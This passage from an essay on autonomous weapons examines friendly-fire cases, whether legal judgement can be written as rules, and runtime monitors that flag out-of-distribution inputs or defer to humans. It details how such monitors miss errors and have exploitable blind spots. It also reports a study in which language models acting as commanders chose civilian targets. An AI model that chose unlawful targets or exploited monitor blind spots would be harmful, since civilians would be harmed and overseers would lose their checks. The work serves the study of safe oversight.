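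The shootdowns of friendly aircraft look like freak accidents when measured against all coalition flights, but like a serious defect when measured against Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

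Both figures are correct. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate per flight means that a large share of the shots hit friendly aircraft. To cut that share to 1 per cent with nine real missiles, the system could have shot down only about one friendly aircraft in every 450,000 flights. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would have revealed little of the problem, so testers need to know the mix of objects that the weapon will meet.

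Hawley reported in 2007 that a series of operational tests had shown the army that the Patriot misclassified targets, but software updates did not fully fix the problem and the information never reached the crews' training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had also warned against relying on automatic mode. Finding a failure does little good unless someone then changes the software or tells the operators what to look for.

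After the Hornet shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the new rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. But a rule meant to prevent friendly fire can also fail by leaving people undefended, so designers should run the same search on the rules for holding fire.

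### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, also received a false warning of a missile attack, and he did not believe it. Scharre's *Army of None* explains that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation because its forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more launches.

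Petrov was the duty officer, and he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. A missile from the United States would take roughly half an hour to arrive, and his superiors would need most of that time, so he had only minutes. He reported a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from sure, and put the odds that the warning was real at about even. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

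The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be too strong, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do and might also have doubted a five-missile attack. The story is also famous because he turned out to be right. If an officer had dismissed a real attack for the same reasons, people would cite the case as an argument for automation.

Petrov's main reason would have been easy to write as a fixed rule that a simple computer could apply, for instance that a warning of fewer than fifty missiles is doubtful until radar confirms it. Petrov's contribution was thinking of the reason that night, when the machine was reporting an attack and nobody had given him such a rule.

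### Ramos's firefight

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistaken judgement. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. The force had already taken several casualties. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

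Everything Ramos knew pointed the same way, much as the second battery's report had reassured the operators who fired on the Hornet. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if each can be wrong without the others. Suppose three observers each mistake a friend for an enemy one time in ten. All three will make that mistake together once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but it could happen nearly one time in ten if the errors have a common cause. On the ridge, the radio intercepts had primed everyone to expect the enemy, and the snipers and gunners may well have been watching the same figures. Petrov was better placed because ground radar works on a different principle from a satellite that looks for the heat of a launch.

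Ramos concludes from this story that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because AI computes probabilities and does not judge. The story does not support this very well, since the judgement that failed was a person's. It better supports Ramos's claim that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered surroundings such as high altitude or the open ocean, which seems a little optimistic given that both Patriot shootdowns happened in the sky.

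### Cummings's four kinds of reasoning

In 2017 the engineer M. L. Cummings offered a general way to predict when a person would do better than a machine. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, extended an older scheme by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. It has four levels, and each copes with more uncertainty than the one before:

- **Skill** is a quick, practised response to what the senses report, such as keeping an aircraft level by watching its gauges.
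- **Rule** means following a stored procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire.
- **Knowledge** is for situations that no procedure quite fits. The person builds a mental picture of what is happening and runs through the options, as the captain who landed on the Hudson did.
- **Expertise** adds judgement and intuition built up over years, which let a person assess a situation quickly without comparing every option.

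Cummings held that computers can outperform people at some tasks on the first two levels, but that people do better at tasks that need knowledge and judgement under significant uncertainty. She argued that algorithms are brittle because they can use only the measurable factors designers chose early on, and may miss a pattern that differs only slightly from those they have already processed. She judged that no drone could yet determine from live video that it had found a particular person and that a strike would kill nobody else.

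This view was reasonable in 2017, but parts of it are out of date. Cummings cited one image recogniser that was right about 16 per cent of the time with 22,000 categories, and others that reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000. The best models now exceed 90 per cent on the standard 1,000-category test. She also judged that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were beyond computers for the time being. AI systems in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both take more than following a stored procedure, so it is no longer safe to assume that a new kind of problem needs a person.

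It is less clear how much of this applies to weapons. A mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can rerun code, but nobody can undo a strike. The most capable models run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once jamming has cut its link. An enemy may also try to deceive the system.

Some uncertainty also comes from missing information rather than weak reasoning. Even the best possible software could not determine from the gun's radar that the tents are full tonight, and neither could a person looking at the same display. A person helps only if they have information the machine lacks, or a way to get it.

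Cummings's scheme can also be used to check whether operators have the expertise their decisions require. In the scheme, experts handle the greatest uncertainty, but the Patriot crews were not experts in this sense. According to Hawley's 2007 report, their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The hardest cases therefore went to people trained to follow rules, and there was little reason to expect them to catch what the computer had missed.

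### Whether judgement can be written as rules

If the gaps in rules came only from haste or carelessness, better rules would eventually close them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in 2009 that machines might one day keep the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, sets out Arkin's case:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war. A US Army survey of troops back from Iraq found some tolerance of abuse and torture.
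2. Machines do not feel fear, anger or frustration. They could also have better sensors, and designers could make them more cautious about harm to civilians.
3. The fair standard is therefore an improvement on soldiers, not perfection.
4. If machines can meet that standard, armies have a moral reason to develop them.

The third point is hard to dispute, as people still make terrible mistakes with modern equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was coming in to land on its carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also lists rushed training and failed equipment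 among the causes. In 2026 the pilot of a Kuwaiti jet was suspected of shooting down American fighters, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports.

These cases support Arkin's argument less than they seem to. The Gettysburg's mistake came at least partly from wrong information, which freedom from anger and fear would not have corrected. Better sensors might have helped, but a machine with the same wrong information might also have fired. In the Tornado's case, the computer itself made the false classification.

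Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, agrees that reducing harm would be an excellent reason to adopt autonomous weapons. But he doubts that following the law is as modest a goal as Arkin suggests, and gives three reasons.

The first difficulty is that laws vary in how specific they are. They fall between computer commands, which are completely specific, and moral rules such as "treat people with respect", which cover countless cases. A soldier has to apply many kinds of law together. Second, laws use ordinary words whose meaning is hard to fix. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, and what this requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable". Finally, no law applies alone. A 1907 rule against killing enemies "treacherously" has long been interpreted as banning assassination, which nobody could guess from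 its wording.

Schieman's best example is medical vehicles, which the Geneva Conventions protect if they are marked with a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even if they seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A machine could follow those rules exactly and still defeat the purpose of the protection, which is to help the wounded. Someone has to weigh the rules against that purpose, and neither the Conventions nor the rules of engagement explain how.

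In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more broadly that machines cannot replicate human moral judgement. They claimed that no list of rules can capture this judgement, because a person could follow any such list to the letter and still act wrongly in some case. In their view, judgement requires a further ability, such as moral imagination, seeing a fact as morally important, or adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together, and machines cannot have such abilities even in principle. They added that even a machine that always made the right choice would not be making it for the right reasons.

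The claim about lists is plausible, and it is enough reason for a designer to expect gaps. But the conclusion depends on the claim about what machines can never do, which is much harder to defend.

It also invites the reply that a learned model does not need a list. Children speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them grammar. A model might likewise learn to comply with the law from many examples of lawful and unlawful attacks, without containing any written version of the law. Schieman admits some sympathy for this reply but answers it in several ways.

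One philosophical answer is that acting in line with a rule is not the same as following it, just as somebody who happens to be wearing shoes is not obeying a rule about shoes. This distinction may matter for blame, but it makes no difference to the people the weapon spares.

A model trained on lawful attacks might learn a rule very close to "never target civilians" but with exceptions that nobody intended. Nobody can inspect the model to see which rule it learned, so the people who have to approve the weapon cannot be confident that it learned the right one. Testing helps only in situations that resemble the tests.

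Schieman also argues that learned models cope badly with cases unlike their training data, and that it's hard to see how a machine could extend a law to a new case without some explicit version of that law. This part of the argument is dated, because language models can now quote a treaty article and apply it to a new situation. Written rules and unexplained pattern-matching are therefore no longer the only options. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, so the problem of approval remains.

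A learned model does not get rid of unsettled terms either, and it makes them harder for a lawyer to see than a written rule does. If the people who labelled its training images counted every man with a rifle as hostile, the model will do the same. Their labels then settle the meaning of "hostile act" without any commander choosing it, and the model may produce a high score in exactly the cases where officers would disagree.

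In *Programmed to Obey*, law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. They point out that the laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them, so a soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to. Their example is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and once saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire, partly because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". A weapon that attacks every lawful target removes the choice not to fire. This could lead to more killing, and both sides would lose the sense that the outcome is still open, which Shany and Shereshevsky regard as part of human dignity.

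They concede that their argument could fail if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. It would also weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes showed restraint, though they see few signs that any state plans this. Critics add that a soldier who has room to show mercy also has room to be cruel. That is true, but the law already forbids such cruelty, while nothing in it would replace the mercy.

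A better objection is that a machine need not use all the force that the law allows. Commanders routinely write rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, and they could do the same for a weapon, even forbidding attacks on anyone who is undressed. But they would have to think of each such case beforehand, and Orwell had presumably not thought of this one until he saw the man.

This matters little for the rocket-defence gun, because nobody has a reason to spare a rocket. For a weapon that attacks people, it is a reason to have a human decide shortly before the attack, even if the facts are right, the rules are clear and the target is lawful.

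## Detecting that a situation lies outside the rules

A weapon can stop or request human input only if a monitor signals that the weapon's rules no longer fit the situation. The simplest monitors compare a few sensor readings with written limits. The most ambitious are meant to predict when a learned model will make a mistake on an ordinary-looking image.

Most research on monitors concerns driving, medicine and aviation, not weapons. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One checked the operating limits, one checked whether each picture resembled the training pictures, and one looked inside the model for signs of error.

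### Checks on operating limits

Operating limits are the places, times, targets and conditions for which testers have approved a weapon. A monitor can check many of them with ordinary if-then rules. For the rocket-defence gun, it might apply this one:

> The system should signal a breach if the commander's one-hour limit has expired, the gun has moved from its surveyed position, the wind exceeds the tested maximum, or any sensor has sent no reading for one second.

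Engineers can read through such a monitor, test each condition and certify the result. The condition about silent sensors matters because a failed wind gauge could otherwise be mistaken for calm weather. A working sensor can also mislead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, mentions software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. If the software treats a reading of 30°F as 30°C, it mistakes a day just below freezing for a warm one.

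A monitor cannot check some limits because no sensor measures the relevant condition. In the landing study, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, tilted no more than 10 degrees to either side, and flying in clear daylight. The picture collection included no weather records, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles. The gun's limit on landing aircraft also has no sensor to check it.

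Training data can also fall outside the limits without anyone noticing. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training pictures with their stated approach path and found that only about 64 per cent were inside it. They removed the rest before training the model.

### Tests for unfamiliar input

A school bus in good weather breaches none of these limits, so a monitor has to examine the picture itself to detect it. Sensor data unlike the data on which a learned model was trained is called an out-of-distribution input. The crudest test for such an input measures properties of the whole picture. The landing study's version measured brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and the variety of pixel values, and flagged any picture with a value at the far edge of the training range. This test can catch fog or a failing camera, but would probably miss the bus.

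Three common measures use the recogniser's own numbers. Suppose a recogniser sorts pictures into the categories truck, bus and person. It computes a raw score for each category, written z₁, z₂ and z₃, and then turns these scores into probabilities. Picture A shows an ordinary truck and gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Picture B shows a farm machine unlike anything in the training images and gets 2, −2 and −3.

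The highest class probability is the largest probability that the recogniser reports:

> p = largest of e^(z₁)/S, e^(z₂)/S and e^(z₃)/S, where S = e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)

The maximum softmax probability measures how strongly the recogniser favours its top category over the others, and a low value is suspicious. It is 403.4/413.5, or 0.98, for picture A (the truck) and 7.39/7.57, also 0.98, for picture B (the farm machine). The values match because the formula depends only on the differences between scores, and the farm machine's raw scores are all four lower than the truck's.

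The energy score uses the sum S, which the division above cancels out:

> E = −ln S

The score measures how much support the picture gives to all the categories together. A higher score means less support, which makes the picture more suspicious. Picture A scores −ln 413.5, or −6.0, and picture B scores −2.0. The farm machine in picture B resembles a truck more than it resembles a bus or a person, but it does not resemble any of them much.

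The Mahalanobis distance goes one step further back, to the features. These are the internal numbers from which the recogniser computes its raw scores.

> D² = smallest, over all categories c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the picture's list of features, μ_c is the average list for category c in the training data, and Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The formula measures how far the picture is from the nearest category, in units of normal variation.

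Suppose there are only two independent features. Trucks average 10 on the first and 5 on the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Two pictures, A and B, both have truck as their nearest category. A has features (12, 5), so D² = (2/2)² = 1. B has features (10, 7), so D² = (2/0.5)² = 16. Both are two units from the average truck, but a difference of two is ordinary for the first feature and extreme for the second.

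In this example two of the measures would flag the farm machine. With other numbers, all three could miss it.

### How to score a detector

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen strange input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

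Suppose three ordinary pictures get distances of 1, 2 and 5, and two strange ones get 4 and 9. Pairing each strange picture with each ordinary one gives six pairs, and the strange picture has the larger distance in five. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector ranks strange inputs as more ordinary than ordinary ones, which can be a sign of a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that mistakenly counted one of the model's own training categories as strange. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

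AUROC summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, but a weapon in use has only one. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise designers to specify a false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. In the example, catching both strange pictures requires a threshold no higher than 4. That threshold also flags the ordinary picture that scored 5, so the false-alarm rate at 100 per cent detection is one in three.

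Neither figure depends on how rare strange inputs are, but rarity matters here as much as it did for the Patriot. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of strange pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones, and one picture in 1,000 is strange. Among 100,000 pictures, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms will be false.

### Why strange things can look familiar

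*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these measures are fundamentally flawed because they don't measure whether an input is something new. When the highest class probability is low, the recogniser is unsure which known category fits, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the input's features are unusual.

In one experiment, a recogniser trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the recogniser had not learned them. Similarly, training a recogniser to tell trucks from tanks does not require it to learn what distinguishes an ambulance from a truck.

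A better formula may not help. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both ordinary and strange images, an advantage no real monitor would have. On the harder image sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds. They found that larger models and more training data did not remove the problem either.

General-purpose image models could do better than a recogniser with three categories because they learn from far more varied data. Hodge and colleagues cite a study of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Once researchers had given CLIP the names of unfamiliar categories, it picked out those that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. Adding the word "ambulance" in the same way would be a real improvement, but someone would still have to think of including it.

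*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising weakness. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin, pills and metal nuts. They labelled the colours of unexpected objects, such as ink marks and colour charts, in 11,355 images.

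Most methods were better at noticing an unexpected object if its colour resembled what the recogniser was trained to examine. In the skin pictures, where this was usually a reddish blemish, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black ink. When the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, most methods again did worse on the unfamiliar colours. The researchers also darkened the hearts in the X-ray training images and retrained the models, which had been better at detecting bright patches. The retrained models were better at detecting dark ones, which is good evidence that the training task caused the effect.

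The truck example shows how this could happen. A picture with features (16, 5) is six units from the average truck, but its D² is only (6/2)² = 9. The farm machine is only two units away but has a D² of 16. The Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to changes in features that normally vary a lot, and Anthony and colleagues found that colour tended to affect those features.

Methods based on features lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the colour was unfamiliar, while methods based on the recogniser's confidence lost 1.5. Despite this smaller loss, the confidence methods scored only 0.51 to 0.76 on charts in familiar colours, where the best feature methods reached 0.97. The confidence methods were mostly ahead on ink in unfamiliar colours. All of these figures use each method's best settings, which a designer would not know in advance.

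Removing the colour-sensitive features narrowed the gap for several methods. Varying the colours during training did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered the recogniser's accuracy by 5.5 points. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to weapons. If it does, a monitor for a system that recognises dull green vehicles might detect an odd green shape more readily than a bright protective marking.

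### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models for the same job and watch for disagreement. Suppose five models give one picture probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 for "truck". The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.01. For another picture they give 0.98, 0.35, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.77. The average is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so a monitor could flag the second picture even though one model gave it a probability of 0.98.

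*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) distinguishes between uncertainty caused by limited or biased training data and uncertainty caused by randomness in the world. Disagreement between the models mainly indicates the first kind. If a truck is so blurred that all five models give it a score of 0.5, there is no disagreement to detect, and the monitor would have to use the low average score instead.

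The main weakness is that models trained on the same images can make the same mistake, as the observers did in Ramos's firefight. All five may give an ambulance 0.95 for "truck". Training them on different data, or using different kinds of sensor, should make shared mistakes less likely. Running five models also takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a burden on a small drone. Hodge and colleagues consider the usual forms of this method good enough for checking a design, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation.

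### Familiar input, wrong answer

A monitor for strange inputs would be most useful if models tended to get those inputs wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a recogniser to sort radar images of vehicles into ten categories. The training images were computer simulations with heavy random noise added, which helps such models cope with real images.

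Their monitor used the recogniser's features to measure the distance between each new image and its nearest neighbour among the training images. It flagged the new image as an outlier if that distance was larger than 99 per cent of the distances between the training images themselves. The table gives the range across the four copies they studied closely.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
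|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects, and pure noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The monitor did well on the photographs and the noise, which a vehicle recogniser should reject. But for three of the four copies, it also flagged most of the clean simulated images, even though the models classified nearly all of those correctly. On the steep-angle images, the copy with the most images flagged as outliers was also the most accurate. The flags had some value on real images, where the models were less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this monitor is not a good substitute for measuring whether the model can do its task.

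On the same simulated images, the share of outliers ranged from 48 to 92 per cent across copies of a recogniser that differed only in their random starting points. A monitor approved with one copy therefore needs new tests if engineers retrain the recogniser.

The other approach is to look for signs of error directly. Dario and colleagues recorded the range of certain internal values during the runway model's correct detections in training, and their third monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside that range. They argue that the highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance belong with this kind of monitor, because both depend on how the model processes the picture. An alarm from either could mean that the picture is strange or that the model has made an error on a normal one, so testers should ask how many errors the measure catches.

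Their main test used 2,212 simulated pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The results per 1,000 pictures were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating limits | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Picture properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal signs of error | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

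The three monitors caught mostly different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Even combined, they missed more than half of the errors and rejected 39 per cent of the correct results. Dario and colleagues say such losses are too high for safety-critical use.

The first two monitors also did little better than chance at picking out errors. Of the pictures that the operating-limits monitor rejected, 22 per cent contained an error, compared with the 20 per cent expected from rejecting pictures at random. Of those rejected by the monitor of internal signs, 38 per cent did. Operating limits are still worth enforcing because nobody has tested the system outside them, but a breach is weak evidence that the model has made a mistake.

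The monitors' ranking changed when the researchers deliberately damaged the pictures. With light random noise, the model was wrong on 319 of every 1,000 pictures. The monitor of internal signs caught 39 of those errors. The monitor of picture properties caught all of them, but only by rejecting 998 of every 1,000 pictures. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the picture-properties monitor caught 60 of 386 errors, perhaps because this blur changed the measured properties less.

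### Off-the-shelf models on military images

Monitors have more to do when a model works outside its training data, and one test shows that object detectors can perform badly there. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors, most of them trained on everyday photographs, on 3,316 frames from 80 new videos of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The researchers had not released this footage, so no developer could have trained on it.

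They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. A report counted as right if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. The best detector scored 29.3 per cent. On a stricter version, none reached 10 per cent for small objects filmed from the air. Some errors were harmless, such as a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel.

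Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. Viewing angle should therefore be one of the operating limits.

The test put tanks and buses into a single "vehicle" category, so its scores do not measure whether a detector can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. Liezenga and colleagues did not test monitors either, but their results point to a difficulty for monitors. If a detector misses a child beside a truck, there is no report about the child for a monitor to check. An empty result would have been suspicious in the landing study, where every picture contained exactly one runway, but it may be correct for a picture of a street.

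### Language models as checkers of the rules

None of these monitors contains the rules of engagement. A picture may be clear, familiar and correctly labelled but show something the rules don't cover. A general-purpose AI model that accepts pictures and text could in principle check for this. It would describe the scene and mark each condition of each rule as met, not met or unclear. It would then flag the situation if a condition was unclear, no rule applied, or two rules required different things.

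Very few studies have tested this idea, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether such a model can recognise that a scene falls outside its rules of engagement.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model a set of rules for guarding a checkpoint and uses a second language model to check its decisions. One rule forbids force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another limits the response to observing and reporting if civilians may be present. Under a third, the system should "default to defensive monitoring" if intent is ambiguous.

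Suppose a driver stops short of the checkpoint and walks forward with a bundle. The rules don't mention bundles, but their default when intent is ambiguous is to watch and wait. Including a default is sensible because it covers situations nobody foresaw, but it works only if the model classifies the driver's intent as ambiguous. If the model confidently misclassified the bundle as a bomb, the system would not apply the default. The second model might not detect the error, especially if it worked from the first model's description of the scene.

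The most relevant quantitative experiment comes from driving. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) studied familiar objects whose meaning had changed, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a fire hose lying across a road. The monitor used the start of a video to predict what the car ought to do, then compared this prediction with what the car did.

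The test used 235 computer-generated clips. The monitor caught 85 of the 110 wrong actions and raised false alarms on 15 of the 125 right ones. The same model without the separate steps caught 59 and raised 9 false alarms. When the prediction was right, the comparison was right in 180 of 181 cases. The model therefore had more trouble working out what the scene called for than applying a stated rule.

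In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard in an unusual form. For a weapon, the first mistake resembles firing at a harmless object, and the second resembles continuing an attack after an unusual reason to stop has appeared.

The monitor's median delay was 47 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip. That is too slow for a rocket that arrives in six seconds, though it might be acceptable for an attack that a planner is still preparing. The monitor also judged actions that had already happened, whereas a weapon's action must be judged before it strikes. Adejumo and colleagues chose the model's instructions partly by testing them on the same clips, so results on new clips could be worse. Larger models might do better, but they are harder to run on board.

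Other driving projects use similar models. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses one to check each scene against written expectations, such as the absence of unexpected objects in the road. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies the approach to real driving data. But traffic rules are public and fairly settled, and a car can usually slow down when the situation is unclear, so success on the road would be only modest evidence that the approach would work for rules of engagement.

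Military tests have mostly examined what language models know or choose. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) also tests for blind spots about international law. A poor score on these tests can show that a model is unfit to check the rules. A good score would be less informative, because an exam question states the relevant facts in words, while a model using a camera would have to identify them from images.

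*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had three models act as commanders in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian objects as targets, with violation rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available, so current rates may differ. Choosing targets is also a different task from checking someone else's choice, but a model that chooses unlawful targets is a poor candidate for detecting them.

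It may be safer to let a language model add caution but never remove it. Its flag could make the weapon hold fire or refer the decision to a person, but its approval would not override any other monitor. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a related design for military staff work, in which software checks each of a language model's actions against obligations already written down. The language model handles messy text, such as evacuation requests, that fixed rules could hardly cover in full. Frequent false flags would still be dangerous for a gun that defends a base, because they could delay its fire.

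### Scenes that are legally new

No test can include every strange thing a weapon might meet. A detector that catches all 300 strange cases in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent statistical bound (3/300). That bound holds only if the cases met in use come from the same source as the test cases. Hodge and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which strange samples the testers choose, and that few researchers have tested these detectors in safety-critical settings. An adversary may also look for and exploit a detector's blind spots, so ordinary tests may overstate how well it will work in war.

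Monitors can also miss a soldier's attempt to surrender. The weapon may be within its permitted area and time, with its sensors working. The image may show a person, a uniform and perhaps a rifle on the ground, all of which appeared many times in training. Several models may correctly classify the person as an enemy soldier. Each monitor could therefore pass the scene correctly by its own standard, even though the law forbids attacking someone who is surrendering.

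A recogniser trained on raised hands and white flags would be well worth building, but it could miss other surrenders. A wounded man may be unable to raise his hands, and others may wave a shirt, call out or walk forward slowly. The meaning of these actions can also depend on what happened a minute earlier, which a single picture does not show. A general-purpose model with access to video and sound might recognise more of these cases than a fixed list would. To find out, testers would need to stage many kinds of surrender, mix them with similar scenes in which nobody is surrendering, and count both misses and false alarms. Without such results, designers have no good reason to rely on a monitor to make the weapon hold fire when someone surrenders.

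## Deciding when to ask a person and what the machine does meanwhile

An alarm from a monitor is a reason to ask a person rather than let the weapon decide alone. Asking takes time and attention, and the person may answer wrongly or not at all. Designers must therefore choose how much doubt justifies asking and what the weapon does until an answer arrives.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a machine reads printed characters and can pass any of them to a clerk. A wrong reading carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and passing a character to the clerk carries a penalty of c. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for guessing is 1 − p, so the machine should pass the character to the clerk whenever 1 − p is more than c.

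Say a smudged character is an O with probability 0.7 and a Q with probability 0.3. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0.2 for refusing, the machine should refuse, because guessing "O" has an average penalty of 0.3. With two possible answers and a penalty of c for refusing, it should refuse whenever the probability of either answer is between c and 1 − c, here 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If the penalty for refusing is more than 0.5, the machine should always guess, since the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

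### The price of a question

Attacking something harmless and failing to stop a real threat are different mistakes, so a weapon's decision rule needs a penalty for each. In this invented example, the penalty is 100 for a wrongful attack, 20 for failing to stop a real threat, and 2 for asking a person. If p is the probability that the target is hostile, the average penalty is 100(1 − p) for attacking and 20p for holding fire.

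| Probability that the target is hostile | Attack | Hold fire | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 1 | 2 | Hold fire |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 | Attack |

Attacking has the lowest expected loss only if 100(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.98. Holding fire has the lowest expected loss only if 20p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.10. If p is between 0.10 and 0.98, the weapon should ask a person.

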